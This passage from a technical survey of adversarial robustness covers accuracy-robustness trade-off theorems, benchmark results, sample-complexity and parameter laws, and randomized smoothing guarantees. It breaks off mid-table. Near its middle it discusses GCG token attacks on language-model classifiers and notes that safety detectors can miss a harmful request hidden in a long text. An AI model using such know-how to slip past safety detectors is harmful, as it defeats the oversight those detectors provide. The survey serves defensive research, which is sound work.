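δ · p/(1 − p)

against an attacker with a budget of 2η or more. To see why, let a be the classifier's error rate when the strong feature is right, and b its error rate when the strong feature is wrong. Its overall error rate is

p · a + (1 − p) · b.

If the strong feature was right, the attack makes the weak features disagree with it. The classifier now faces the same conflict as on an unaltered input whose strong feature is wrong. There, siding with the strong feature was an error, which happened with probability b. Here, it gives the correct label, again with probability b. By the same reasoning, the classifier is right with probability a on the remaining inputs, so its accuracy under attack is

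p · b + (1 − p) · a.

If the error rate δ is 1%, b can be at most 1% / 5% = 20%, because the strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs. Robust accuracy is then at most 95% × 20% = 19%. A classifier with 96% accuracy could have a robust accuracy of up to 76%. More training data would not raise these limits, because the theorem covers every classifier.

If the strong feature is +1 and the weak features look typical of −1, the label is over three million times as likely to be −1 as +1, so a classifier that changes its answer to −1 is making the best available guess. The attack counts as a success only because the definition compares that answer with the original label. The theorem is therefore most relevant to real images if their weak features are ones that people ignore. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that networks rely on such features.

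### What dimension contributes

With η = 3/√n, adding weak features makes each one less informative while the average stays equally reliable:

| Weak features (n) | Accuracy of one weak feature | Accuracy of their average | ℓ∞ budget that reverses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62% | 99.9% | 0.6 |
| 3,072 | 52% | 99.9% | 0.108 |
| 150,528 | 50.3% | 99.9% | 0.015 |

In high dimensions, a classifier can be very accurate by combining features that are almost useless individually, and an attacker can reverse such features with tiny changes. With 36 or fewer weak features, the attacker would need to change each one by at least 1, and a change that large is enough to erase the strong feature as well. The ℓ2 length of the attack, however, is 2η√n = 6 for every n, so a higher dimension only spreads the same Euclidean distance over more features.

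The result also depends on η shrinking as n grows. If every new feature were as informative as each of the first hundred, η would stay at 0.3 and the budget at 0.6.

### Errors near the decision boundary

A trade-off between accuracy and robustness can arise even in one dimension. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) give an example with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and labels that alternate in stripes of width ε. A classifier that reproduces the stripes makes no ordinary errors, but an attacker who can move inputs by up to ε can change its answer on every one, whereas a classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong on half the inputs with or without an attack. Under the error-region definition, the first classifier would have no adversarial examples, because its answers are correct for the moved inputs.

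Zhang and colleagues split robust error, the share of inputs on which an attack succeeds or the classifier is already wrong, into two parts:

robust error = ordinary error + boundary error.

Boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. Their training method, TRADES, penalises the two parts separately. For two classes, let f(x) be the network's score, whose sign determines the label, and let φ be a loss that is small when its argument is large and positive. TRADES minimises the average of

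φ(f(x) · y) + max φ(f(x) · f(x′)/λ),

where the maximum is over all x′ within the budget. The first term rewards correct answers on the original inputs. The second rewards scores that keep their sign under attack, and does not use the true label at all. A small λ gives more weight to robustness. On the striped data, the solution approaches the constant classifier as λ falls towards zero and the striped one as λ grows.

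The split does not imply that reducing one kind of error must increase the other. That depends on the data.

### An exact answer for normal distributions

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, found the best robust classifier for two normally distributed classes. The classes have means μ and −μ and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the attacker can move each point by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε, which is smaller than the length of μ. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, error regions with flat edges expand most slowly, so a flat decision boundary is best. The attacker then does best by pushing every point straight towards the boundary, which has the same effect as moving each mean a distance ε towards the other.

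If the classes are equally common, the best boundary is halfway between the means for any such ε. The most accurate classifier is then also the most robust, so there is no trade-off.

Unequal class sizes produce a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. For example, suppose each class mean is at distance 1 from their midpoint, the perturbation budget is 0.5 and one class makes up 20% of the data. The boundary that minimises ordinary error then gives 11.2% ordinary error and 20.8% robust error. The boundary that minimises robust error is closer to the rarer class and gives 13.7% ordinary error and 18.6% robust error. No classifier, however large its training set, achieves both 11.2% ordinary error and 18.6% robust error.

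When three classes lie along a line, the best robust classifier may never predict the middle one. If the region assigned to a class is narrower than 2ε, a perturbation of size at most ε can push any point in it across a boundary, so assigning that region to the neighboring classes can reduce robust error. Dobriban and colleagues show this for a middle class that makes up 30% of the data.

The input dimension n affects these results only through the length of μ. For the weak features of Tsipras and colleagues, that length is η√n = 3 for every n. Against an ℓ2 attack of length 1, the averaging classifier is right 97.7% of the time, whether there are 100 features or 150,528. Its accuracy falls as n grows if the ℓ∞ budget is fixed instead, because the same ℓ∞ budget then allows a longer ℓ2 change.

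For ℓ∞ attacks, Dobriban and colleagues show that the best linear classifier subtracts ε from the size of each coordinate of the mean and gives no weight to coordinates smaller than ε. Tsipras and colleagues found a similar cutoff in linear classifiers trained to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels produced an even more robust classifier, but it was less accurate than one trained the same way on all pixels.

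### Distances between classes of real images

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the trade-off is not inherent in image classification. They searched four datasets for the closest pairs of images with different labels. If every such pair is more than 2ε apart, the regions that an attacker can reach from the two classes do not overlap. These are the smallest ℓ∞ distances they found:

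| Dataset | Budget ε | 2ε | Between two training images | Between a test and a training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad categories. The distances exclude a few duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images, such as three of SVHN's 73,257 training images. Even the closest CIFAR-10 pair differs by 54 brightness levels in at least one pixel value, while two attacks of eight levels each could close a gap of at most 16.

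Yang and colleagues prove that when classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and withstands every attack of size r. It gives each input the label of the class with the closest member. As in Pal and colleagues' theorem about localised data, the gap is too wide for an attack of size r to bring an image closer to another class than to its own.

Trained networks still fall short of what the theorem allows. Yang and colleagues attribute this to poor generalisation, where a network's learning carries over badly from its training images to new ones. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of about 93% on training images but only 43.5% on test images. Its clean accuracy was 99.8% on training images and 83.5% on test images.

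They then tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to improve generalisation. With TRADES on SVHN, dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. The gap in robust accuracy between training and test images shrank from 33 points to 8. On CIFAR-10, dropout helped TRADES but slightly reduced the robust accuracy of standard adversarial training. These experiments used a ten-step attack, so robust accuracy might be lower under stronger attacks.

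### What the distances leave open

Constructing Yang and colleagues' classifier requires knowing where all the members of each class are, including images that nobody has collected. They acknowledge that distances in existing datasets do not guarantee perfect accuracy on the whole distribution, but argue that images confusingly close to another class must be rare, since none appear in the test sets.

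However, the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. In a sample of 50,000 inputs with 3,072 weak features, the two closest inputs with opposite labels would be about 3.8 apart in ℓ∞ distance, nearly 18 times 2ε, where ε is the budget of the attack that reverses every weak feature. A classifier could therefore be correct on all 50,000 inputs and everywhere within ε of them, but by the theorem, no classifier can be both over 99% accurate and similarly robust on new inputs. The test is easy to pass in high dimension because two inputs are close in ℓ∞ distance only if all their values nearly match.

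Yang and colleagues also object that the theorem needs a budget of at least 2η, while typical budgets are much smaller than the distances they measured. This comparison doesn't show whether typical budgets are too small to reverse the images' weak features, because η is a shift in the average of a whole class and the distances are between individual images. In the example above, η is 0.054 and the smallest distance is 3.8.

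The two results are compatible. Yang and colleagues show that the images in standard datasets do not themselves force a trade-off at the usual perturbation budgets. Tsipras and colleagues show that a distribution can force one on new inputs, but not that photographs come from such a distribution. Human vision is some evidence that they don't, since people can still recognise photographs after small changes. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use fragile features that people ignore.

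If generalisation is the main problem, more data and better training should improve clean and robust accuracy together. If weak features are the main problem, some loss of accuracy should remain however much data there is.

### Accuracy and robustness on current leaderboards

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of white-box and black-box attacks. It also records lower robust accuracies when attacks tailored to a model find them. These are selected RobustBench results for CIFAR-10 as of April 2026, for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

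| Network | Year | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | – | none | 94.78% | 0% |
| WideResNet-34-10, adversarial training | 2018 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES (budget 0.031) | 2019 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 2024 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

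The last of these ranked first on the leaderboard, whose newest entries also dated from 2024. It beat the 2018 network by about 7 points in clean accuracy and about 30 points in robust accuracy. Most of the early loss of clean accuracy was therefore avoidable, as Yang and colleagues argued, although the later networks were also larger.

A trade-off still appears among the best models. A 2024 system that combines a robust network with an accurate one reached 95.19% clean accuracy, 1.5 points above the leading model, but its robust accuracy was 4 points lower, at 69.71%.

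The leading network's robust accuracy is still 20 points below its clean accuracy. In the terms of Zhang and colleagues, its ordinary error is 6.3% and its boundary error is at least 20.0%, because measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value. Zhang and colleagues originally reported about 57% robust accuracy for TRADES, but stronger attacks reduced this to 53%. A modification to the leading network appeared to raise its robust accuracy to 75.28%, but a tailored attack lowered this to 73.10%, below the unmodified network's robust accuracy.

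The measured loss of clean accuracy depends on which ordinary model a robust model is compared with. The leader's clean accuracy is only 1.1 points below that of the ordinary WideResNet-28-10, but that network is smaller and older. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary models of the same architecture and found losses of 4.8 to 7.8 points. Those robust models reached at most 64% robust accuracy, so these losses may not apply to the leader. The ten best ordinary models had a median accuracy of 99.44%, nearly 6 points above the leader's.

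The gaps are wider on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10. The top RobustBench entry there had 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy, while *VanillaBench* reports about 92% accuracy for the best ordinary models.

ImageNet results depend heavily on the number of classes and the budget. On the broad categories of Restricted ImageNet, Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network had 90.3% clean and 82.3% robust accuracy, compared with 93.5% and 7.9% for an ordinary network. Their budget of 0.005 was only about 1.3 brightness levels. On the full dataset, with 1,000 classes and the usual budget of 4/255, the most robust networks with up to about 100 million parameters had reached roughly 56% robust accuracy by 2023.

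## How data, model size and guarantees scale with dimension

The most robust CIFAR-10 networks get part of their advantage from training on millions of generated images. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) had already proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that a robust classifier can need many more training examples than an accurate one, and that the gap widens as the input dimension n grows. A robust classifier exists for their data, so high dimension makes it harder to learn but not impossible. Other theorems show that high dimension can also increase the number of parameters a robust model needs and the difficulty of proving that no attack can succeed.

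### Examples needed for two normal classes

In the main model of Schmidt and colleagues, two equally common classes follow normal distributions with means θ and −θ. The entries of θ are about 1 in size, and each input coordinate has a standard deviation σ that can be as large as a constant times n^(1/4).

A single labelled example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy. The classifier multiplies the example by its label, +1 or −1, and uses the result as its weights. In the score for a new input, the signal θ contributes about n and the noise about σ²√n, which stays below a fixed fraction of n if σ is at most of order n^(1/4). With n = 150,528 and σ = 12.8, the error rate is about 1%, even though the noise in each value is about 13 times as large as the signal.

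These weights are mostly noise, which makes them easy to exploit. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or about 0.8 · ε · σ · n. For ε = 0.25, that is 2.6n, far more than the signal of n, so the attack succeeds on nearly every input. Averaging N examples divides the noise in the weights by √N. The attack's effect falls below n once N exceeds about 0.64 · ε²σ². Because σ² grows as √n, the required N does too. Here, 14 training examples are enough for 99% robust accuracy.

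A cleverer algorithm could not do much better. The proof treats the entries of θ as random normal values and has four steps:

1. After N examples, the best estimate of θ is their average (with signs matched to the labels), shrunk towards zero. Call it z.
2. Given those examples, a new input from one class is normally distributed around z, and a new input from the other is distributed around −z with the same spread.
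3. The attacker subtracts z from the first class and adds it to the second. The two classes now look identical, so no classifier can be right more than half the time.
4. This attack is within the budget if no entry of z exceeds ε, which holds when N is below roughly ε²σ²/(2 ln n).

The number of examples needed is therefore at least of order ε²√n/ln n, close to the ε²√n that are enough for averaging. The attack makes the same change to every input in a class and does not depend on the classifier, so it transfers between all models trained on the same examples.

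The result depends heavily on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose values are all +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need on the order of √n examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds every value to +1 or −1, whichever is nearer, needs only one, because rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. Adding a rounding layer greatly reduced the number of training images that networks needed to be robust on MNIST, where images are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

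### Unlabelled and generated images

The extra examples do not need labels. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues train an ordinary classifier on the few labelled examples, use it to label the rest and then train a robust classifier on everything. In the model with two normal classes, this needs only a constant factor more examples than if all of them were labelled. Wrong labels weaken the average's component along θ, but the noise still averages out as long as most labels are right. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) proves a similar result.

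Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled photographs to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and trained on guessed labels for them. Compared with the earlier TRADES network, accuracy under their strongest attack rose from 55.4% to 62.5%, and clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. Ordinary training on the same data gave 96.4% clean accuracy but no robustness. On SVHN, replacing the guessed labels with the true ones raised accuracy by at most one percentage point. Irrelevant images are a bigger problem than wrong labels. In the theoretical model, if only a share α of the unlabelled data belongs to the two classes, the number of relevant examples needed grows by a factor of 1/α.

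Image generators then removed the need to collect photographs. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far this approach can go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and fitted the loss with

loss = A/P^α + B/N^β + E,

where P is the number of parameters and N the number of images. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and images, and both B and E depend on the quality of the generator. According to the fit, P and N should grow at about the same rate as computing power increases. The previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was therefore too large for its training budget. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, beat it by about one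 percentage point.

The fitted law also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. The best network in the study reached 73.71% robust accuracy with a little over 10²¹.

The remaining 10% may be impossible to reach because the attacks make some images hard even for people to recognize. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong. Assuming people would label all the others correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the 2,629 images no longer clearly showed the original object. In 39% of those 727, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label.

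This was a small study, but it qualifies Yang and colleagues' finding that CIFAR-10's classes are far apart compared with the usual budget. A change of at most eight levels per value can still make people see some images as another class. A classifier with a perfect benchmark score would have to disagree with people about those images. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49% and the estimate for people is 96.46%, so most of the gap remains.

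*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) extends such measurements to text, using spam classifiers built on Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes. The goal of adversarial training was to hold the success rate of GCG, an attack that uses gradients to choose which tokens to swap, to 10% or less. The computation needed grew as model size to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), but fell as a share of pretraining computation, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. Training against random token changes did not reach the target at any size.

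Extra computation at inference time can also help. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found this for models that accept images, provided that the contents of the attacked data were close enough to the training data. With light adversarial training, the extra computation helped even against strong white-box attacks.

### Parameters needed for a smooth fit

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, derive a price in model size. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that a model's output can change per unit of ℓ2 distance. If the output for an image is 1 and the label changes at 0, an attacker has to move the image by at least 1/L. For inputs of length about 1, a model with P parameters that closely fits N noisy labels must have

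L ≥ √(N · n/P),

up to constants and logarithmic factors. With one parameter per example, L is at least about √n, or 388 for a 224×224 colour image. Keeping L constant takes about N · n parameters.

The law makes three assumptions:

- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. Spheres, cubes and normal distributions qualify, as do mixtures of a limited number of such distributions.
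- The labels contain noise that the inputs cannot predict, and the model's training error is below the noise level. The model has therefore memorised some of the noise.
- The parameters have limited size, and the output changes smoothly with them.

The proof counts functions. In the simplest case, the labels are random and the model must fit them exactly:

1. Choose a function with Lipschitz constant L before seeing the data. By isoperimetry, it cannot equal +1 on a large share of inputs and −1 on another large share. One of those shares is at most about exp(−n/L²).
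2. About half the examples have the label with the tiny share, so the function fits all N labels with probability of about exp(−N · n/L²), ignoring constants.
3. If there are M such functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most M times as large.
4. A model with P parameters, each set to limited precision, can represent roughly e^P different functions. One of them is likely to fit only if P is at least about N · n/L², which rearranges to the law.

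A simple construction shows that about N · n parameters can also be enough. It places a smooth bump around each training input, with a height equal to that input's label. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are far enough apart that the bumps do not overlap. Each bump needs n numbers for its position and one for its height, so the total is N(n + 1) parameters.

### Estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

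Bubeck and Sellke call their application to real images highly speculative, partly because nobody knows which dimension to use. For MNIST's 60,000 images, they take an effective dimension between 15 and 150, so their law predicts that a robust model needs about 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. In earlier adversarial training experiments, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. They consider their prediction a much better match for these results than the classical rule of one parameter per example. But 200,000 is about three times 60,000 and a fifth of a million, so the results favour their law only if the later gains in accuracy count too.

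For ImageNet's 14 million images, they assume an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the pixel count. The estimate varies enormously with this choice:

| Dimension used for ImageNet | Value | N · n |
|---|---|---|
| Natural image classes, as measured by Salvatore and colleagues | about 20 | 3 × 10⁸ |
| Upper neighbour-based estimate of Pope and colleagues | 43 | 6 × 10⁸ |
| Effective dimension implied by Bubeck and Sellke's estimate | about 700 to 7,000 | 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ |
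| Number of input values | 150,528 | 2 × 10¹² |

The networks researchers had trained for robustness on ImageNet by 2021 had 10⁸ to 10⁹ parameters. According to the first two rows of the table, some were already large enough. Bubeck and Sellke would object that the intrinsic dimension alone is too low, because data packed into a smaller region behave as if they had more dimensions. For a sphere of radius r, the effective dimension is the intrinsic dimension divided by r². An intrinsic dimension of 40 and a radius of 0.1 would give 4,000, which is within their range.

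Language models have since passed 10¹¹ parameters. The largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion, but its training data contained more than 15 trillion tokens, or about 37 per parameter. A model with so few parameters per token probably cannot memorise the noise in its data, in which case the law does not apply to it. The same reasoning explains why training on generated images can make a CIFAR-10 network of the same size more robust. The extra images increase N · n, but a network that sees each image about once has little chance to memorise its label.

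### Why enough parameters do not guarantee robustness

The law gives a minimum model size for a smooth fit. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) emphasises that exceeding this minimum means only that a smooth fit might exist. Training may still find a fragile fit, as Vardi and colleagues proved for two-layer networks.

A large model is not always necessary either. If the labels contain no noise, a small smooth function may fit them perfectly. For example, a single threshold on distance from the origin separates the two concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues for any n. Even with noisy labels, stopping training before the network memorises the noise avoids the law's conclusion. Training a large network and then compressing it into a small one doesn't avoid that conclusion unless the large network is exponentially large.

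The law concerns training error and smoothness, measured by the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, but robust accuracy on a benchmark depends on new images and the slopes near them. Bubeck and Sellke describe the relationship between smoothness and robust accuracy as an open problem.

The law is much weaker without isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* finds that on the order of N parameters may be enough for general distributions. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites a lower bound on L of order N^(1/n) for such distributions. For 14 million images and a dimension of 40, this bound is only about 1.5, and it approaches 1 as the dimension grows. The paper also lists extensions of the original law to common classification losses.

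### The guarantee from noisy copies

With two classes, the majority vote of randomised smoothing withstands every change with an ℓ2 length below σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is the share of noisy copies that get the winning label. The guarantee holds for any underlying network because it is calculated for the worst possible one. Among all classifiers that give the winning label to a share p of the copies, the most fragile has a flat boundary at distance σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the input. Moving the input directly towards that boundary by a distance r lowers the share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which reaches one half when r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). With more than two classes, the vote withstands changes shorter than (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two most common labels.

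The defender has to estimate p from a sample. Carmon and colleagues used 10,000 copies with σ = 0.25 and allowed a 0.1% chance of error. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the defender can conclude only that p is at least 99.93%, so the radius cannot exceed 0.80. A million copies would raise the limit to just 1.09.

The input dimension n does not appear in the formula for the certified ℓ2 radius. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an upper bound on this radius that contains the factor 5/√n, and concludes that the radius shrinks as n grows. But the other factor in the bound is the typical length of the noise, about σ√n for normal noise with standard deviation σ, so the bound is about 5σ for every n.

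For an ℓ∞ budget, the guarantee does depend on dimension. A change of ε in every value has ℓ2 length ε√n, so the guaranteed ℓ∞ radius is the ℓ2 radius divided by √n. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers a change of 2.3 brightness levels per value for a CIFAR-10 image, but only a third of a level for an image with 150,528 values, which is too small for an ordinary image file to record. For such files, the guarantee still covers a change of one level in any 16,256 of the values, about 11% of them. Reaching the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of 6.1. With p at 99.93%, σ would have to be 1.9, almost twice the full range from black to white.

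### Whether different noise could help

Normal noise is close to the best choice. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, considered any noise that is independent and identically distributed across values. Their proof uses a classifier that depends only on the sum of an input's values. The noise in that sum has standard deviation σ√n, while an attacker who adds ε to every value shifts the sum by εn, so the attack succeeds once ε is a modest multiple of σ/√n that depends on the vote shares. Some kinds of noise are much worse, such as noise uniform between −b and b on each value, for which the ℓ∞ radius is less than 2b/n.

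*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) removed the assumption of independence. To protect every possible classifier, the noise distribution must stay almost the same after any shift the attacker may make, so the noise in the direction of the shift must be at least comparable in size to the shift. An ℓ∞ budget of ε allows shifts of length ε√n in many perpendicular directions. The squared noise over those directions adds up to order ε²n², or ε²n per value. The noise variance must therefore grow in proportion to n for at least 99% of the values.

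Whether a classifier can tolerate that much noise depends on what the extra values contain. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) recounts an argument by Cohen and colleagues, who proved the ℓ2 guarantee in its current form, that larger images allow more noise. Suppose each pixel becomes a b×b block of copies. Averaging each block divides the noise by b, so the classifier can tolerate b times as much. The ℓ2 radius and √n both grow by a factor of b, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. The guarantee shrinks when the extra pixels carry fine detail that the classifier needs and stronger noise would hide.

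The impossibility proofs cover guarantees that use only the vote shares and must hold for every classifier, so a defender with more information can avoid their limits. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* describes methods that reduce the data's dimension first or sample from a second noise distribution. Pal and colleagues' MNIST classifier also uses low-dimensional structure.

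Other methods analyse the network itself and prove that no change to the input within an ℓ∞ budget can alter its prediction. Researchers have mostly applied them to small networks and images. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) follows recent practice and uses a seven-layer network on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. TinyImageNet images are 64×64 pixels, and the budget for them was a single brightness level.

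### Guarantees for changed tokens

Smoothing works better against token changes than against ℓ∞ changes. Blum and colleagues note that discrete noise already provides guarantees against a limited number of changed values. For example, a text classifier can label copies of a text in which each token is hidden with probability h. A label that wins a share p of the copies keeps at least p − (1 − h^d) of them after d tokens are replaced, and it stays the majority answer while this exceeds one half. This bound doesn't depend on the length of the text or the size of the vocabulary.

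The guarantee can even cover more replacements in a longer text. Suppose a classifier always recognises the right label from about 20 visible tokens. The defender can then set h to leave about 20 tokens visible. For a text of 200 tokens, h is 0.9 and the guarantee covers six replacements. For 2,000 tokens, h is 0.99 and the guarantee covers 68. Both are about 3% of the text.

This requires the evidence for the label to be spread throughout the text, as the topic of an article usually is. But a copy that shows 1% of the tokens will rarely reveal a single harmful request inside a long harmless document. The guarantees that Chen and colleagues calculated for real safety detectors average only a few tokens.

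## Measurements of image data and of what trained networks accept

The theorems proving that adversarial examples are unavoidable for every classifier assume that images spread widely through the space of possible inputs. Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, but researchers have tested this assumption on samples, and their results suggest that it fails for common image datasets at the perturbation sizes attackers use. Other researchers have therefore estimated how much of the input space trained networks assign to each class.

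### Estimating concentration from samples

Measurements of image data need to estimate how slowly an error region of a given size can grow. If every region containing 5% of images expands to cover 99% of them within the perturbation budget, no classifier with a 5% error rate can be robust. But if even one such region grows only to 10%, concentration of measure does not rule out a classifier with 90% robust accuracy.

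In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar and colleagues estimated a region's probability as the share of sample images inside it, and searched only among simple shapes. The shapes must also stay simple when expanded, or a region could weave between the sample images and seem to grow slowly on them while growing quickly on new ones. This happened when they tried regions defined by a neural network.

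For ℓ∞ budgets, their regions were everything outside a set of boxes. The search ranked images by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, grouped those with the closest neighbours into clusters and drew a box around each cluster. An error region far from dense clusters does not cover them when it expands. For ℓ2 budgets, they used unions of balls. They proved that the estimates approach the true value as the numbers of shapes and samples grow together, although their search may not find the best shapes.

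On CIFAR-10, a region containing 5.9% of test images grew to 18.1% under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They also searched for regions about as large as the error rates of two adversarially trained networks from 2018:

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Error source | Ordinary error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Trained network | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Region found by the search | 1.35% | 8.28% |
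| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Trained network | 12.70% | 52.96% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Region found by the search | 14.22% | 29.21% |

Concentration could account for most of the MNIST network's errors under attack, but for little more than half of the CIFAR-10 network's. Even these figures may overstate its role, because a better search might find regions that grow more slowly. For an ℓ2 budget of 1.5 on MNIST, a leading network failed on 20% of images, while a region about as large as the network's initial error region grew only to 2.1%.

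### Regions with a flat edge

In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) used a better search, over half-spaces, and found regions that grow more slowly. A half-space contains the images for which some weighted sum of the input values falls below a threshold. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε can change that sum by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The best half-spaces therefore have a weighted sum that varies a lot between images but changes little under attack.

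They looked for such weights among the data's principal components, the perpendicular directions along which images vary most, and raised the weights to various powers. They checked the method on 784 independent normal variables, for which the exact answer is known. If an attacker can move each variable by up to one standard deviation, a region containing 5% of the probability must grow to contain at least 26.0%. The half-space method found a region that grew to 26.4%, while the best region from the older method grew to 89.8%.

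Prescott and colleagues measured how much half-spaces grew on images that the search had not used. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, a half-space containing 5.2% of images grew to contain only 6.3%. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, a half-space grew from 1.25% to 1.75%. Concentration alone would therefore allow a CIFAR-10 classifier with an error rate of about 5% to reach 93.7% robust accuracy.

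The ℓ∞ result is less informative about photographs than it seems, because data spread evenly over the cube would give a similar result. In such data, an error region that depends on a single pixel value grows by only about 3 percentage points when an attacker can change each value by eight levels.

In the ℓ2 measurements, real images behave differently from evenly spread data. By the inequality behind the cube theorem, any region holding 5% of evenly spread data would expand to hold at least a third of it under an ℓ2 budget of 0.49. On CIFAR-10, Mahloujifar and colleagues found a region that grew only from 5.1% to 5.8% of the data under the same budget.

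### Errors on ambiguous images

To make use of a slow-growing region, we would need to train a classifier that is wrong everywhere inside the region and right everywhere outside it. There may be no training method that can do this.

*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) illustrates the problem using two normally distributed classes. The error region that grows most slowly is at the far edge of one class, where inputs are easiest to classify. A trained classifier would get those inputs right and make its mistakes near the boundary between the classes.

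They therefore restricted the search to regions containing images that people find ambiguous. CIFAR-10H, a collection of human labels for CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, records how often people chose each class. The label uncertainty of an image is

1 − (share choosing the official label) + (largest share choosing any other label).

The score is 0 when everyone agrees with the official label and 2 when everyone agrees on a different one. If 60% of people say "dog", 40% say "cat" and the official label is "dog", the score is 0.8. More than 80% of the images score below 0.1. The errors of leading robust networks had average scores between 0.17 and 0.23, so Zhang and Evans required the average score in an error region to be at least 0.17.

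For classifiers with an ordinary error rate of at least 8%, this requirement lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy at 8/255 from about 90% to 82%. The best network at the time reached 66%. By these estimates, ordinary error accounts for about 8 of its 34 percentage points of robust error, concentration for 2 and ambiguous images for 8, leaving 16 unexplained. The leading network on RobustBench has since reached 73.7%.

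The 82% limit is an estimate that a better search could raise, just as using half-spaces raised the earlier limits. The search used unions of hypercubes and only 5,000 training images. The 90% figure appears to come from the half-space method, so part of the difference between the two limits may come from the choice of shapes.

Very ambiguous images are also too rare to explain most failures. When Zhang and Evans let Carmon and colleagues' network abstain on the most ambiguous 2% of test images, its robust accuracy rose only from 59.5% to 60.4%.

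### How little of the cube a class fills

MNIST and CIFAR-10 images are small, so these estimates do not show what happens as n grows. To find out, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same images to several sizes and measured how localised each class was. Their three datasets contained images of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, images of 30 kinds of food, and artificial images from 10 generators, with each generator as a class.

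For each class, they computed the n principal components and measured the range of the images along each one. Multiplying the n ranges gives the volume of a box that is aligned with the components and just contains every image. They summarise this volume with the exponent

λ = −ln(volume)/n,

so the volume is exp(−λn), and a typical side of the box has length exp(−λ). For comparison, they drew similar boxes around random samples from each whole dataset. These are the values of λ, averaged over classes where there are several:

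| Images in the box | 32×32 | 48×48 | 64×64 | 96×96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class of seeds | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
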